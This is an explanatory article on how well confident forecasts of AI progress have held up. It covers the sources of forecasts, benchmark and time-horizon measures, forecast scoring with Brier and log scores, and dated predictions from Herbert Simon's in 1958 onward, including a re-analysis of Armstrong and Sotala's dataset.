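# How accurate confident forecasts of AI progress have been, and why AI capability grows unevenly

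## Forecasts, forecasters and the sources of AI progress

AI forecasting means predicting what artificial intelligence will be able to do, and when. A forecast includes a date, a probability or both, so that others can check it later. Researchers have made such forecasts since the 1950s, and more recently company leaders, survey panels and forecasting tournaments have added many more. Enough of the dates have passed to compare the forecasts with what happened.

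In April 2024 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and founder of the AI company xAI, said that AI smarter than any one human would probably exist around the end of 2025, as Morris reported in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (2024). In January 2026, on a panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland, Musk said he now thought such AI might arrive by the end of 2026, and no later than 2027, according to NDTV.

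Another forecast from the same period erred in the opposite direction, by underestimating progress. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems (seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize). Their median answer was about 2054, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-made solution to one of the seven, on the equations of fluid flow.

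These two wrong predictions don't show whether people generally expect too much or too little of AI, because they came from different kinds of people and were about different things.

### Who makes the forecasts, and where

The best-known forecasts come from company leaders, who make them in interviews and essays and on stages such as Davos. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. At Davos in January 2026 he predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. Both statements appear in a review of the field from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has many definitions. Theirs is a system that performs most economically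 valuable work at or above human level.)

Company leaders have seen systems that the public has not, which is a reason to listen to them, but they also have something to sell. Around the time of his 2024 interview, Musk was trying to persuade investors to put billions into xAI, as Morris pointed out. Sarma and colleagues give some weight to the argument that large technology firms back their words with more than $300 billion a year. But they note that the biggest spenders are often the people with the boldest timelines, so the spending is poor independent confirmation of those timelines. A firm may also spend heavily only because it fears that a rival will get there first.

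Academic researchers also make forecasts, and some of them work for AI companies. Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, was Meta's chief AI scientist in October 2024 when he said that human-level AI would take several years if not a decade, and possibly much longer. He holds that language models of the current design cannot reach human level because they lack an internal model of the world and the capacity to plan. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has broader doubts about how far deep learning itself can go. Nearly all current AI relies on this method, in which a program adjusts a large network of numbers until its outputs fit the data.

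The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that firms and institutions take up new technology slowly, so a person can agree with them and still expect very capable AI soon. A news story that quotes Marcus and Narayanan together as "the sceptics" probably misrepresents at least one of them, because they doubt different things.

Surveys gather the opinions of many less famous people. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series, which polls researchers who publish at leading AI venues. According to its summary page, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, it had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. For the 2024 round, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and about one in ten people replied, according to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Staff of the leading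 AI companies are probably scarce in that sample, because those companies now publish less at the venues where the team found its names. The results came out in September 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old.

Other surveys sampled quite different people, so "experts think" can refer to any of several groups. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, surveyed 339 experts chosen from industry, academia and policy every month. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, let anyone submit forecasts, and most people came through its newsletter and posts on X. Most of the 421 people in its 2025 survey were early in their careers. Half of the 421 expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

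In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities for precisely worded questions, and the organisers score them once the answers are known. People with an excellent record in earlier tournaments, usually on geopolitics, are called superforecasters. It is unclear whether their skill carries over to AI, because they earned the title on short-range questions of a familiar type. Websites such as Metaculus run similar contests all year round and publish the participants' combined prediction.

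Finally, some forecasters build models. Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model of 2020 estimated when developers could afford as much computation as the human brain seems to require, and put the median date for transformative AI around 2050. Other modellers extend a measured trend or write a detailed year-by-year scenario, as *AI 2027* did in 2025. A model's great merit is that critics can see each assumption and change it. Sarma and colleagues note, for example, that modest changes to the biological estimates shift Cotra's date by decades.

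The categories overlap a good deal. Cotra also entered the AI Digest survey and came third. Todd published his own essay on AI timelines and later joined the expert panel.

### Four things a forecast can be about

The easiest forecasts to check are those about scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks for AI models. FrontierMath, for example, consists of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can verify. OSWorld consists of simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. Eventually, models score so close to the maximum on a benchmark that it can no longer be used to compare them. Researchers call this saturation.

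Two other measures cover a wider range of ability than a single test can. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure and estimated a 50% time horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. A time horizon measures task difficulty, and a model may finish the tasks much faster than a person would. Epoch AI computes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model, from the model's results on 41 benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set the scale in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5.

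A capability is broader than a benchmark score because it is the ability to do a kind of work wherever it comes up, including in conditions no test designer arranged. Epoch AI cautions, for example, that a top score on RE-Bench, METR's benchmark of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, would not prove that AI could take over AI research. RE-Bench tasks come with quick, clear feedback, while a working AI researcher handles several things at once in millions of lines of code.

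METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* similarly warns that a model with an eight-hour time horizon on METR's measure could not do every job that fills an eight-hour day. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and resemble work one might give a new hire who knows nothing about the project. A program can score the results. Most jobs, by contrast, involve other people and goals that no program can score.

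The next target is use, meaning how many people or firms employ a capability once it exists. According to El País (Uruguay)'s *A pesar de lo que parece, entre las promesas de la IA*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. This combines a forecast of use with a forecast of its effect, since agents could join the workforce without changing what companies produce. A forecast of use alone comes from the expert panel that Murphy and colleagues questioned, whose median member expected AI to assist in 18% of US working hours by 2030.

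Effects on jobs or growth come last in the chain and depend on much besides AI, so a forecaster can be broadly right about the direction of a capability and still be wrong about jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who later won a Nobel Prize, predicted that computers would take over reading medical scans from radiologists within about five years. In a June 2026 interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), Hinton estimated that federal regulators had approved about a hundred AI systems for interpreting scans. But he said he had missed that "healthcare is elastic", meaning that hospitals order more scans when they become cheaper to read. He had also based his picture of the whole profession on one former student, who only interpreted scans and never talked to people.

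Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it is deployed and when it affects society. They observe that computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist, while economists forecast its economic effect. A forecast of AGI by 2030 and a forecast of no major effect on employment until 2045 may therefore both be right. The length of these gaps is disputed. American factories took two to four decades to show broad productivity gains from electricity, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

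Even a careful survey can produce answers that seem inconsistent. The 2024 AI Impacts survey asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and respondents gave a 50% chance of this by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Occupations are presumably made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Portfolio reports that the survey team does not know why they are 56 years apart, though differences in definition and wording probably explain some of the gap.

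### How developers make and improve a language model

Most recent forecasts concern large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. In the first stage of building one, called pretraining, developers train a network of billions of adjustable numbers on a very large body of text. The network predicts the next word in a passage (strictly, the next fragment of a word). The training program compares this with the real text, then shifts all the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of repetitions, the network has learned grammar, many facts and some ability to reason, because all of these help it predict what comes next.

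For years the main way to get a better model was to train a bigger network on more text with more computation. Error falls in a fairly regular way as these inputs grow. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year at the frontier since 2010, according to figures that Sarma and colleagues cite.

A pretrained model only continues text, so developers train it further to do what users want. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training adjusts the model towards the ones that scored well. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a new direction for research, according to Newsroom America's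 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the METR tests it covers, models had to design new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. One reason AI improves unevenly is that the training signal is much stronger for some skills than for others.

Developers can also let a trained model compute for longer before it answers. Reasoning models, common since September 2024, first write out long working, in which they try an approach, check it and may drop it for another. This requires more computation for each question but not a larger network. An international panel of experts produces the AI100 study every five years. According to *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), the study describes a shift of effort towards this kind of reasoning as pretraining runs into limits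 on data and computing power.

Better algorithms help at every stage. If a new training method reaches the same result with a third of the computation, a developer with the same machines can do three times as much. Analysts account for this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. If compute doubles and efficiency triples, effective compute grows sixfold. Outsiders find algorithmic progress hard to forecast, partly because companies keep their best techniques secret.

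The last driver is the software around the model, called a scaffold. It gives the model tools, such as a web browser or a place to run code, and feeds the results back so the model can take another step. A model running in this loop is called an agent. In March 2025, Todd argued that four drivers of AI progress would all keep working through 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer computation at answering time and scaffolding.

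AI has begun to contribute to AI research. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research and attributed most of a recent speed-up there to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

### What "non-linear" means

Progress is linear when it adds the same amount in each period, and non-linear when it speeds up, slows down or jumps. The three invented models of progress below all start at 10 on an index with no upper limit and reach 60 five years later.

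| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Accelerating | 10 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 38 | 60 |
| Stepped | 10 | 10 | 10 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Suppose a forecaster in year 2 calculates the average yearly gain so far and extends it to year 5. With steady growth, the forecast is 60, which is correct. With accelerating growth, the average gain is 3 points a year and the forecast is 25, less than half the true figure. With stepped growth, the forecaster sees no gain and predicts 10. A second forecaster looks at the stepped row in year 3, just after the jump, and takes its 50 points as the new yearly pace. That forecast is 160. Both forecasters extended the latest trend, but with stepped growth the first forecast is far too low and the second is far too high.

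Whether growth looks linear depends on the scale. A quantity that doubles every year curves upward on an ordinary scale but forms a straight line on a logarithmic one.

AI scores can jump on one test while barely changing on another. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, the best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 24%, according to Epoch AI. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the best score rose from 55% to about 72%. On RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches human experts, it rose from 0.60 to 0.61.

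## How a forecast is scored

To score a forecast, the scorer finds the forecaster's exact words, specifies the target and the deadline, chooses the evidence, judges the outcome, and compares the forecast with what a very simple method would have predicted. Tournament organisers do most of this before anyone answers, but someone scoring a remark from an interview has to do it afterwards, which leaves them a lot of discretion.

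### From a remark to a verdict

On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" (transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He was more careful about his twelve-month forecast, saying "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of the code.

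Three days later, Fortune (2025) paraphrased "the code" as "all the code produced". The article quoted the twelve-month sentence correctly, but its photo caption dropped the "may" and reported Amodei as saying that AI would write all code within a year. Anyone who scored the caption would be scoring a bolder forecast than he made.

In *Dario Amodei*, an early 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei complained that people had taken him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer software engineers. The transcript of his original prediction supports him on this point too, because he said right afterward that programmers would still have to specify what the software should do and judge whether a design was secure.

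Even the prediction's exact wording leaves unclear what to measure, because "the code" could mean several things. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated the share of code written by AI at Amodei's company about seven months after the prediction. For code in general, The Information published an estimate that Anthropic's chatbot Claude had produced from industry surveys.

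| Meaning of "the code" | Estimated share written by AI | Did it reach 90%? |
|---|---|---|
| All code everywhere | About 40% | No |
| All code that goes into production | 20–25% | No |
| Code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase | About 50% | No |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that run once | Closer to 90% than to 50% | Perhaps |
| Merged code on some Anthropic teams | About 90% | Yes |

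Amodei told Patel that the prediction had come true "at least at some places", though he called it "a very weak criterion". Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, counted merged code at Anthropic and concluded that the prediction had probably failed. Limiting the count to Anthropic was generous, since Amodei had not limited his claim to the company. jessicata, who grades AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong, called the prediction "False in the relevant sense" and rejected the number of lines as a relevant measure.

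A forecast's deadline matters as much as its target. The six months given in the speech ended on 10 September 2025. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, wrote that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated, according to Fortune (2026). If he was right, the forecast came true for Anthropic, but possibly months late. A scorer who looked only at the January figure could mark the forecast as correct.

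Cherny's figure also comes from a social media post by someone with a product to promote. Amodei's numbers varied. In September 2025 he said "70, 80, 90%", and later he called 90% "absolutely true", then added that it applied to many teams and "not uniformly". Redwood Research would prefer a figure in an official document that explains what Anthropic counted.

Benchmarks provide cleaner evidence, but it can be incomplete. The organisers of the 2025 AI Digest survey settled its RE-Bench question using Google's Gemini 3 Pro's score on five of the benchmark's seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks other leading models might have scored higher if someone had tested them. The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for AI persuasion, but OpenAI then removed that category from its framework, so the question had no answer.

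Finally, a scorer who wants a number has to turn the forecaster's words into a probability. "Might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, depending on the context (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, *Forecasting Tournaments*, 2014). Redwood Research took "three to six months" to mean that Amodei's median was about four and a half months, and inferred a 65% chance of success within six months. That is a reasonable guess, but Amodei never gave a probability. Anthropic has also written that "we expect" powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research could not tell what probability the company meant (*What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*).

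### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

Once a forecast has a probability and an outcome, the arithmetic is simple. Let *p* be the probability the forecaster gave, and let *o* be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Over *N* questions:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × the sum of (*p* − *o*)²

A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible score is 1. A person who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. (Some tournaments add up the squared gaps for "yes" and "no" separately, which doubles every figure.)

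The logarithmic score, or log loss, uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Log loss = −ln(*p*) if the event happened, and −ln(1 − *p*) if it did not

Lower is again better, and scorers again average over questions. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 5% chance and another gives it 30%.

| | Forecaster who said 5% | Forecaster who said 30% |
|---|---|---|
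| Brier score if it happens | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Brier score if it does not | 0.003 | 0.09 |
| Log loss if it happens | 3.00 | 1.20 |
| Log loss if it does not | 0.05 | 0.36 |

If the event happens, both forecasters wrongly thought it unlikely, but the one who said 5% gets a much worse score. A simple count of right and wrong answers would score them equally.

Under both scores, a forecaster can expect to do best by reporting the probability she believes. Suppose she believes the chance is *q* but reports *p*. Her expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². This changes with *p* at the rate 2(*p* − *q*), so it is lowest when *p* equals *q*, and she can't improve it by exaggerating or hedging. Her expected log loss is also lowest when *p* equals *q*.

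The Brier score and log loss treat extreme confidence differently. If a forecaster had said 1% instead of 5% and the event happened, the Brier score would rise only from 0.90 to 0.98, while the log loss would rise from 3.00 to 4.61. At 0%, the log loss would be infinite. The choice of score therefore matters most for forecasters who call something impossible or certain.

Scores that use base-2 logarithms are measured in bits, and a forecaster who leads by one bit gave the actual outcome twice the probability that the other forecaster did. Redwood Research's author guessed that he would have won "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei on the coding prediction. If Amodei gave the prediction a 65% chance of coming true within six months, he gave it a 35% chance of failing. A rival who gave it a 70% chance of failing would be exactly one bit ahead if the prediction failed.

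### Calibration needs many forecasts

This doesn't show that the forecaster was wrong to say 5%, since events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so it can't be measured from a single event.

Suppose the same two people answer 20 similar questions, one always saying 5% and the other always saying 30%. If one of the 20 events happens, the first person is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.05, against 0.11 for the second. If six happen, the second person is perfectly calibrated and has the better score, 0.21 against 0.27. When the first event happened, nobody could have known whether it would be the only one or the first of six.

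To be useful, a forecaster must be well calibrated and also able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Someone who knows that 30% of events of a certain kind happen, and says 30% every time, is well calibrated but can't tell which ones are more likely. The psychologist Philip Tetlock therefore also scored discrimination, which Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, describes as giving probabilities near 1 to things that happen and near 0 to things that don't.

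AI forecasts are also hard to score because the answers to different questions tend to move together. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld correlate with scores on coding and research benchmarks. If one new training method raises scores on five benchmarks, a forecaster who didn't foresee it will miss all five questions for the same reason. Those misses are weaker evidence of poor judgement than five independent misses would be. Sarma and colleagues point out that too few forecasts about artificial general intelligence have resolved to check anyone's calibration.

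Many AI forecasts give a range of scores or dates instead of a probability for a yes-or-no event. Interval coverage is the equivalent of calibration for these forecasts. If a forecaster gives 80% intervals for 50 quantities, about 40 of the true values should fall inside. If only 25 do, the intervals are too narrow and the forecaster is overconfident.

Forecasters can achieve high coverage by giving very wide intervals, so scorers can use a rule that also penalizes width. For an 80% interval, the standard penalty is the width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome fell outside the interval. If a benchmark score comes out at 55, the penalty is 20 for an interval of 40 to 60 and 60 for an interval of 20 to 80. If the score is 65, the penalty for the narrow interval rises to 70, while the penalty for the wide one is still 60.

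### Two baselines

A forecast's score means little without a baseline to compare it with. The no-change baseline predicts that the latest known value will stay the same. Another baseline, trend extrapolation, predicts that the value will keep changing at its recent rate.

Suppose the best score on a benchmark rose from 30% to 50% last year. Assuming no change gives a forecast of 50% for next year, and extending the trend gives 70%. A forecaster predicts 60%, and the result is 72%. Her forecast is off by 12 points, compared with 22 for the no-change forecast and 2 for the trend. It shows that she knew AI would improve, but it adds nothing to what she could have learned by extending last year's trend.

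The starting figure for a no-change forecast has to be current. In the 2025 survey, the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88% and the result was 80.9%, an error of about 7 points. OpenAI's o3 had already scored 71.7%, so a no-change forecast would have been about 9 points off, nearly as good as the median. But the survey originally displayed an older best score of 55%, and some respondents reasoned from it. A no-change forecast starting from 55% would have been off by 26 points, which makes the same median forecast look excellent.

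Trend extrapolation requires more choices, such as how many past years to use and whether to draw the straight line on an ordinary or a logarithmic scale. A scorer who picks these after seeing the result can make the baseline easier or harder to beat.

People often use a coin flip as the baseline for yes-or-no questions, but it can be a poor one. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The report argues that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of its predictions concerned unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. Someone who predicted that nothing unusual would happen would score well without saying anything of interest.

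A 48% hit rate is impressive if such events normally happen one time in ten, but nobody can work out how impressive it is without a probability or a base rate for each prediction.

### Pace, for scenarios

Scenarios often give no probability for each development. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) instead scores the group's own scenario, *AI 2027*, by pace. One simple way to calculate pace is to divide the time the scenario allowed for reaching some level by the time it actually took. If the scenario forecast a level for month 6 and it was reached in month 9, the pace was 6/9, or about 0.67. A pace of 1 means progress was on schedule, and a pace of 2 means it was twice as fast as forecast.

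The group then uses the result to adjust its expectations for later events. At a pace of 0.67, an event the scenario placed in month 24 would happen in month 36. This assumes the pace stays the same, but the AI Futures Project expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

Measuring pace separates late predictions from wrong ones, but the result depends on how the grader averages. Seven of the scenario's 15 quantitative predictions concerned computing power. The group found a pace of 58–66% by averaging over categories, 75% by averaging over individual predictions, and 84% by taking the median of individual predictions. It prefers the category figure because it considers computing power less informative than direct signs of capability.

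A revised starting point can distort the measure too. For example, a scenario might have AI making researchers 1.3 times as fast at the start and 1.5 times as fast six months later. If the modellers then decide that the true starting figure was 1.1, and measure 1.3 after six months, the figure has risen by 0.2, as forecast. But it has only reached the scenario's starting level, so the measured pace is zero. One of the *AI 2027* graders wrote on the blog Second Thoughts that a very low measured pace of 17%, for AI's effect on research speed, came mostly from such a revision.

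### What goes wrong when people score old forecasts

Old forecasts are rarely a fair sample of what people believed. Journalists are more likely to write up a researcher who makes bold claims about the near future than one who expects little to change. Optimists about AI are also more likely to become AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) gives rough guesses that voluntary public statements put human-level AI less than a decade earlier than surveys do, and that choosing an optimistic group of people could shift the median forecast by around two decades. Biases of this size would be large compared with the errors people usually argue about.

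jessicata's yearly list is a good example. Most of the predictions about 2025 on it overestimated AI, and jessicata warns that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive results. The list is good evidence about the people on it and poor evidence about what researchers in general expected. The remedy is to choose the set before knowing the answers, by scoring every response to a survey or every prediction in an annual series.

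Judges also know the outcome, which affects their memory as well as their reading of vague words. According to Collins, many of the experts in Tetlock's study later claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they had. LeCompte reports in *Expert Political Judgment* that they also remembered other people's forecasts as less accurate than those forecasts were. Forecasters who grade themselves also have an interest in the result, and the State of AI team tells readers to be suspicious of its partial hits.

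Forecasters who miss often say that they were right but early, or that the event almost happened. Sometimes this is true. In 2023 the State of AI team predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. The team marked this as a miss in 2024, but says that the prediction later came true. It defends counting late predictions as misses, arguing that a forecast with no deadline can't fail. A scorer can record both the miss and the length of the delay, provided they do the same for rival forecasters. In Tetlock's study, experts who used the "almost happened" defence for themselves tended to refuse it to their opponents.

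The last bias comes from scoring forecasts before their deadlines. If an event has already happened, a forecast that it would happen by 2040 has succeeded, and a forecast that it would not happen before 2040 has failed. If it hasn't happened, neither forecast can be scored yet. A bold forecast about next year can soon be scored as right or wrong.

A forecast that something won't happen by a deadline can be proved wrong early, but it can't be proved right until the deadline passes. In 2025, for example, Matthew Barnett predicted on jessicata's list that US economic growth would not exceed 15% in any year from 2025 to 2029. Counting only settled claims can therefore make such forecasts look worse than they are. Suppose sceptics make ten claims that various things won't happen before 2040, and eight will turn out to be right. If the two failures come by 2026, someone who counts only settled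 claims that year will find two failures and no successes. A fair tally lists the open claims beside the settled ones and compares forecasts with similar deadlines.

### Confidence, fame and accuracy

Tetlock's study is the main evidence on whether confident and famous experts forecast well. It began in the mid-1980s, ran for almost 20 years and led to the 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and by 2003 he had 82,361 forecasts (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007, *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*). Tetlock and colleagues later counted about 29,000, probably because most questions asked for three probabilities and they treated each set as one prediction.

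A typical question offered three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert rated how likely each one was. Tetlock compared the experts' answers with those of undergraduates, well-informed non-specialists, simple statistical models, and a strategy he nicknamed the chimp, which gave every outcome an equal chance.

The experts barely beat random guessing and lost to the better statistical models. They did about as well as the non-specialists and better than the students. They were also overconfident. Tetlock said in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton) that when they were 90% sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time.

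Years of experience made no clear difference to accuracy, but style of thinking did. Tetlock used "hedgehogs" for people who explain everything with one big idea, and "foxes" for people who combine many ideas and doubt all of them. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination. When events proved them wrong, foxes changed their views by 59% of the amount required by probability theory, and hedgehogs by 19%.

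Menand's *Everybody's an Expert* quotes Tetlock as writing that "experts in demand" were more overconfident than colleagues who got less public attention. According to an extract from Tetlock's book in Stafforini's *quotes balance foxes and hedgehogs*, experts who tended to argue "on the one hand, on the other hand" were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) and less prominent (0.28). These correlations are modest: squaring them shows that this style of thinking accounts for about 14% of the variation in overconfidence and 8% of the variation in prominence, so there must have been plenty of famous experts with good judgement. Tetlock thought the influence ran both ways, because the media and confident people seek each other out.

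The economist Bryan Caplan, who admires the book, objected to the choice of questions. He pointed out in Bet On It's *Tackling Tetlock* that Tetlock had left out questions experts would find too easy, which are the ones where expert knowledge would show. He added in Bet On It's *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* that the three preset answer options had made it too easy for the chimp to score well. The study therefore shows that experts are overconfident on contested questions, not that they know nothing. Most of the well-known questions about AI timelines are contested, so Caplan's objection is a weak defense of AI forecasters.

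Bueno de Mesquita (2010), a political scientist, was unsurprised by the result because, in his view, expertise is knowing facts rather than turning them into predictions. He argued in *Judging Judgment* that some forecasting models do much better than experts.

Others defended the hedgehogs. Tschoegl and Armstrong note that the hedgehogs' average forecast was close to the foxes', since optimists and pessimists cancelled out. Consulting both optimistic and pessimistic hedgehogs shows how far apart the plausible outcomes are, which is useful for planning even when each hedgehog is usually wrong. The economist John Cochrane also defended the hedgehogs. In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner replied that the book and a later symposium had already considered all of his arguments. For instance, Tetlock had tried giving extra credit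 for bold predictions that came true and adjusting for question difficulty, and LeCompte reports that no reasonable adjustment let the hedgehogs catch up.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the experts had little reason to do their best, because Tetlock had promised them anonymity to overcome their wariness about taking part, and there were no public winners or losers. From 2011 his team competed in a public tournament, sponsored by the US intelligence community, that used Brier scores to grade forecasts on more than 200 questions. The team's forecasters were about as free of overconfidence as weather forecasters. The team had also trained many of them and selected the best, so the scoring can't fully explain this result.

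## Dated predictions by prominent figures, 1958 to 2026

Well-known people have made dated forecasts about AI since the field's first years. In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and would write music with "considerable aesthetic value". He and his collaborator Allen Newell published the forecasts in 1958. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, about 40 years after Simon's talk.

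Many early researchers thought that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought, according to a history quoted in Muehlhauser's (2016) Open Philanthropy Project review of early AI forecasts. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could do nothing except play chess. Someone who had correctly predicted the year of that victory in 1957 would still have been wrong about what it meant for AI.

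Simon also wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date this to 1965, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960. He doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. In other words, people would keep doing the jobs where machines had the smallest lead over them.

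Comparative advantage determines who does a job when people and machines could both do it, so people can keep jobs that machines are able to do. The context shows that Simon didn't expect mass unemployment, but it doesn't justify his claim about what machines could do, which had failed by 1980 and was still false in 1985.

Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell in the 1990s, and the prediction was wrong.

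Minsky may never have made the boldest forecast attributed to him. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The reporter, Brad Darrach, misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that the robot could explore the moon for months, although it could barely get down a straight corridor. A researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach said many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context.

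Minsky later said that around 1970 he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who thought an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to 400 years. But the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing this view dates from 1981.

Muehlhauser concludes that the hype of 1956 to 1973 was real but that people often exaggerate it. Many researchers were more cautious than those who are usually quoted. In 1960 the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider wrote that people and computers might work as partners for 15 years, then added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while the largest group, 42%, correctly expected them to take more than 50.

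### Is AI always twenty years away?

The mathematician I.J. Good changed his forecast for machine intelligence several times. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he gave 1978, 16 years away, as the date of an explosion in machine intelligence. In 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, about 24 years away.

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the old joke that human-level AI is always about twenty years off. They used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, which researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the median of a survey, so a survey of dozens of researchers counted no more than one person's remark.

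Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed had a similar spread. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert forecasts looked no different from amateur ones, or from past failures.

They also tested and rejected a theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

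Four years later, Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the comparison of experts with non-experts was invalid. The published spreadsheet had no column for whether a predictor was an expert. The 62 "experts" matched the entries marked "expert authority", one of eight possible answers in a column that recorded how each prediction had been justified. An AI researcher who gave reasons for a date was therefore counted as a non-expert. Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, among others, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, confirmed the mistake and pointed out that Grace could find it only because the data were public.

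Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them, warning that the data were very sparse.

| Forecasters | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, and the people trying to build AGI are the most optimistic. Predictions do cluster at around twenty years away, but the cluster includes only about a third of them, and AI Impacts found little evidence that a bias causes it.

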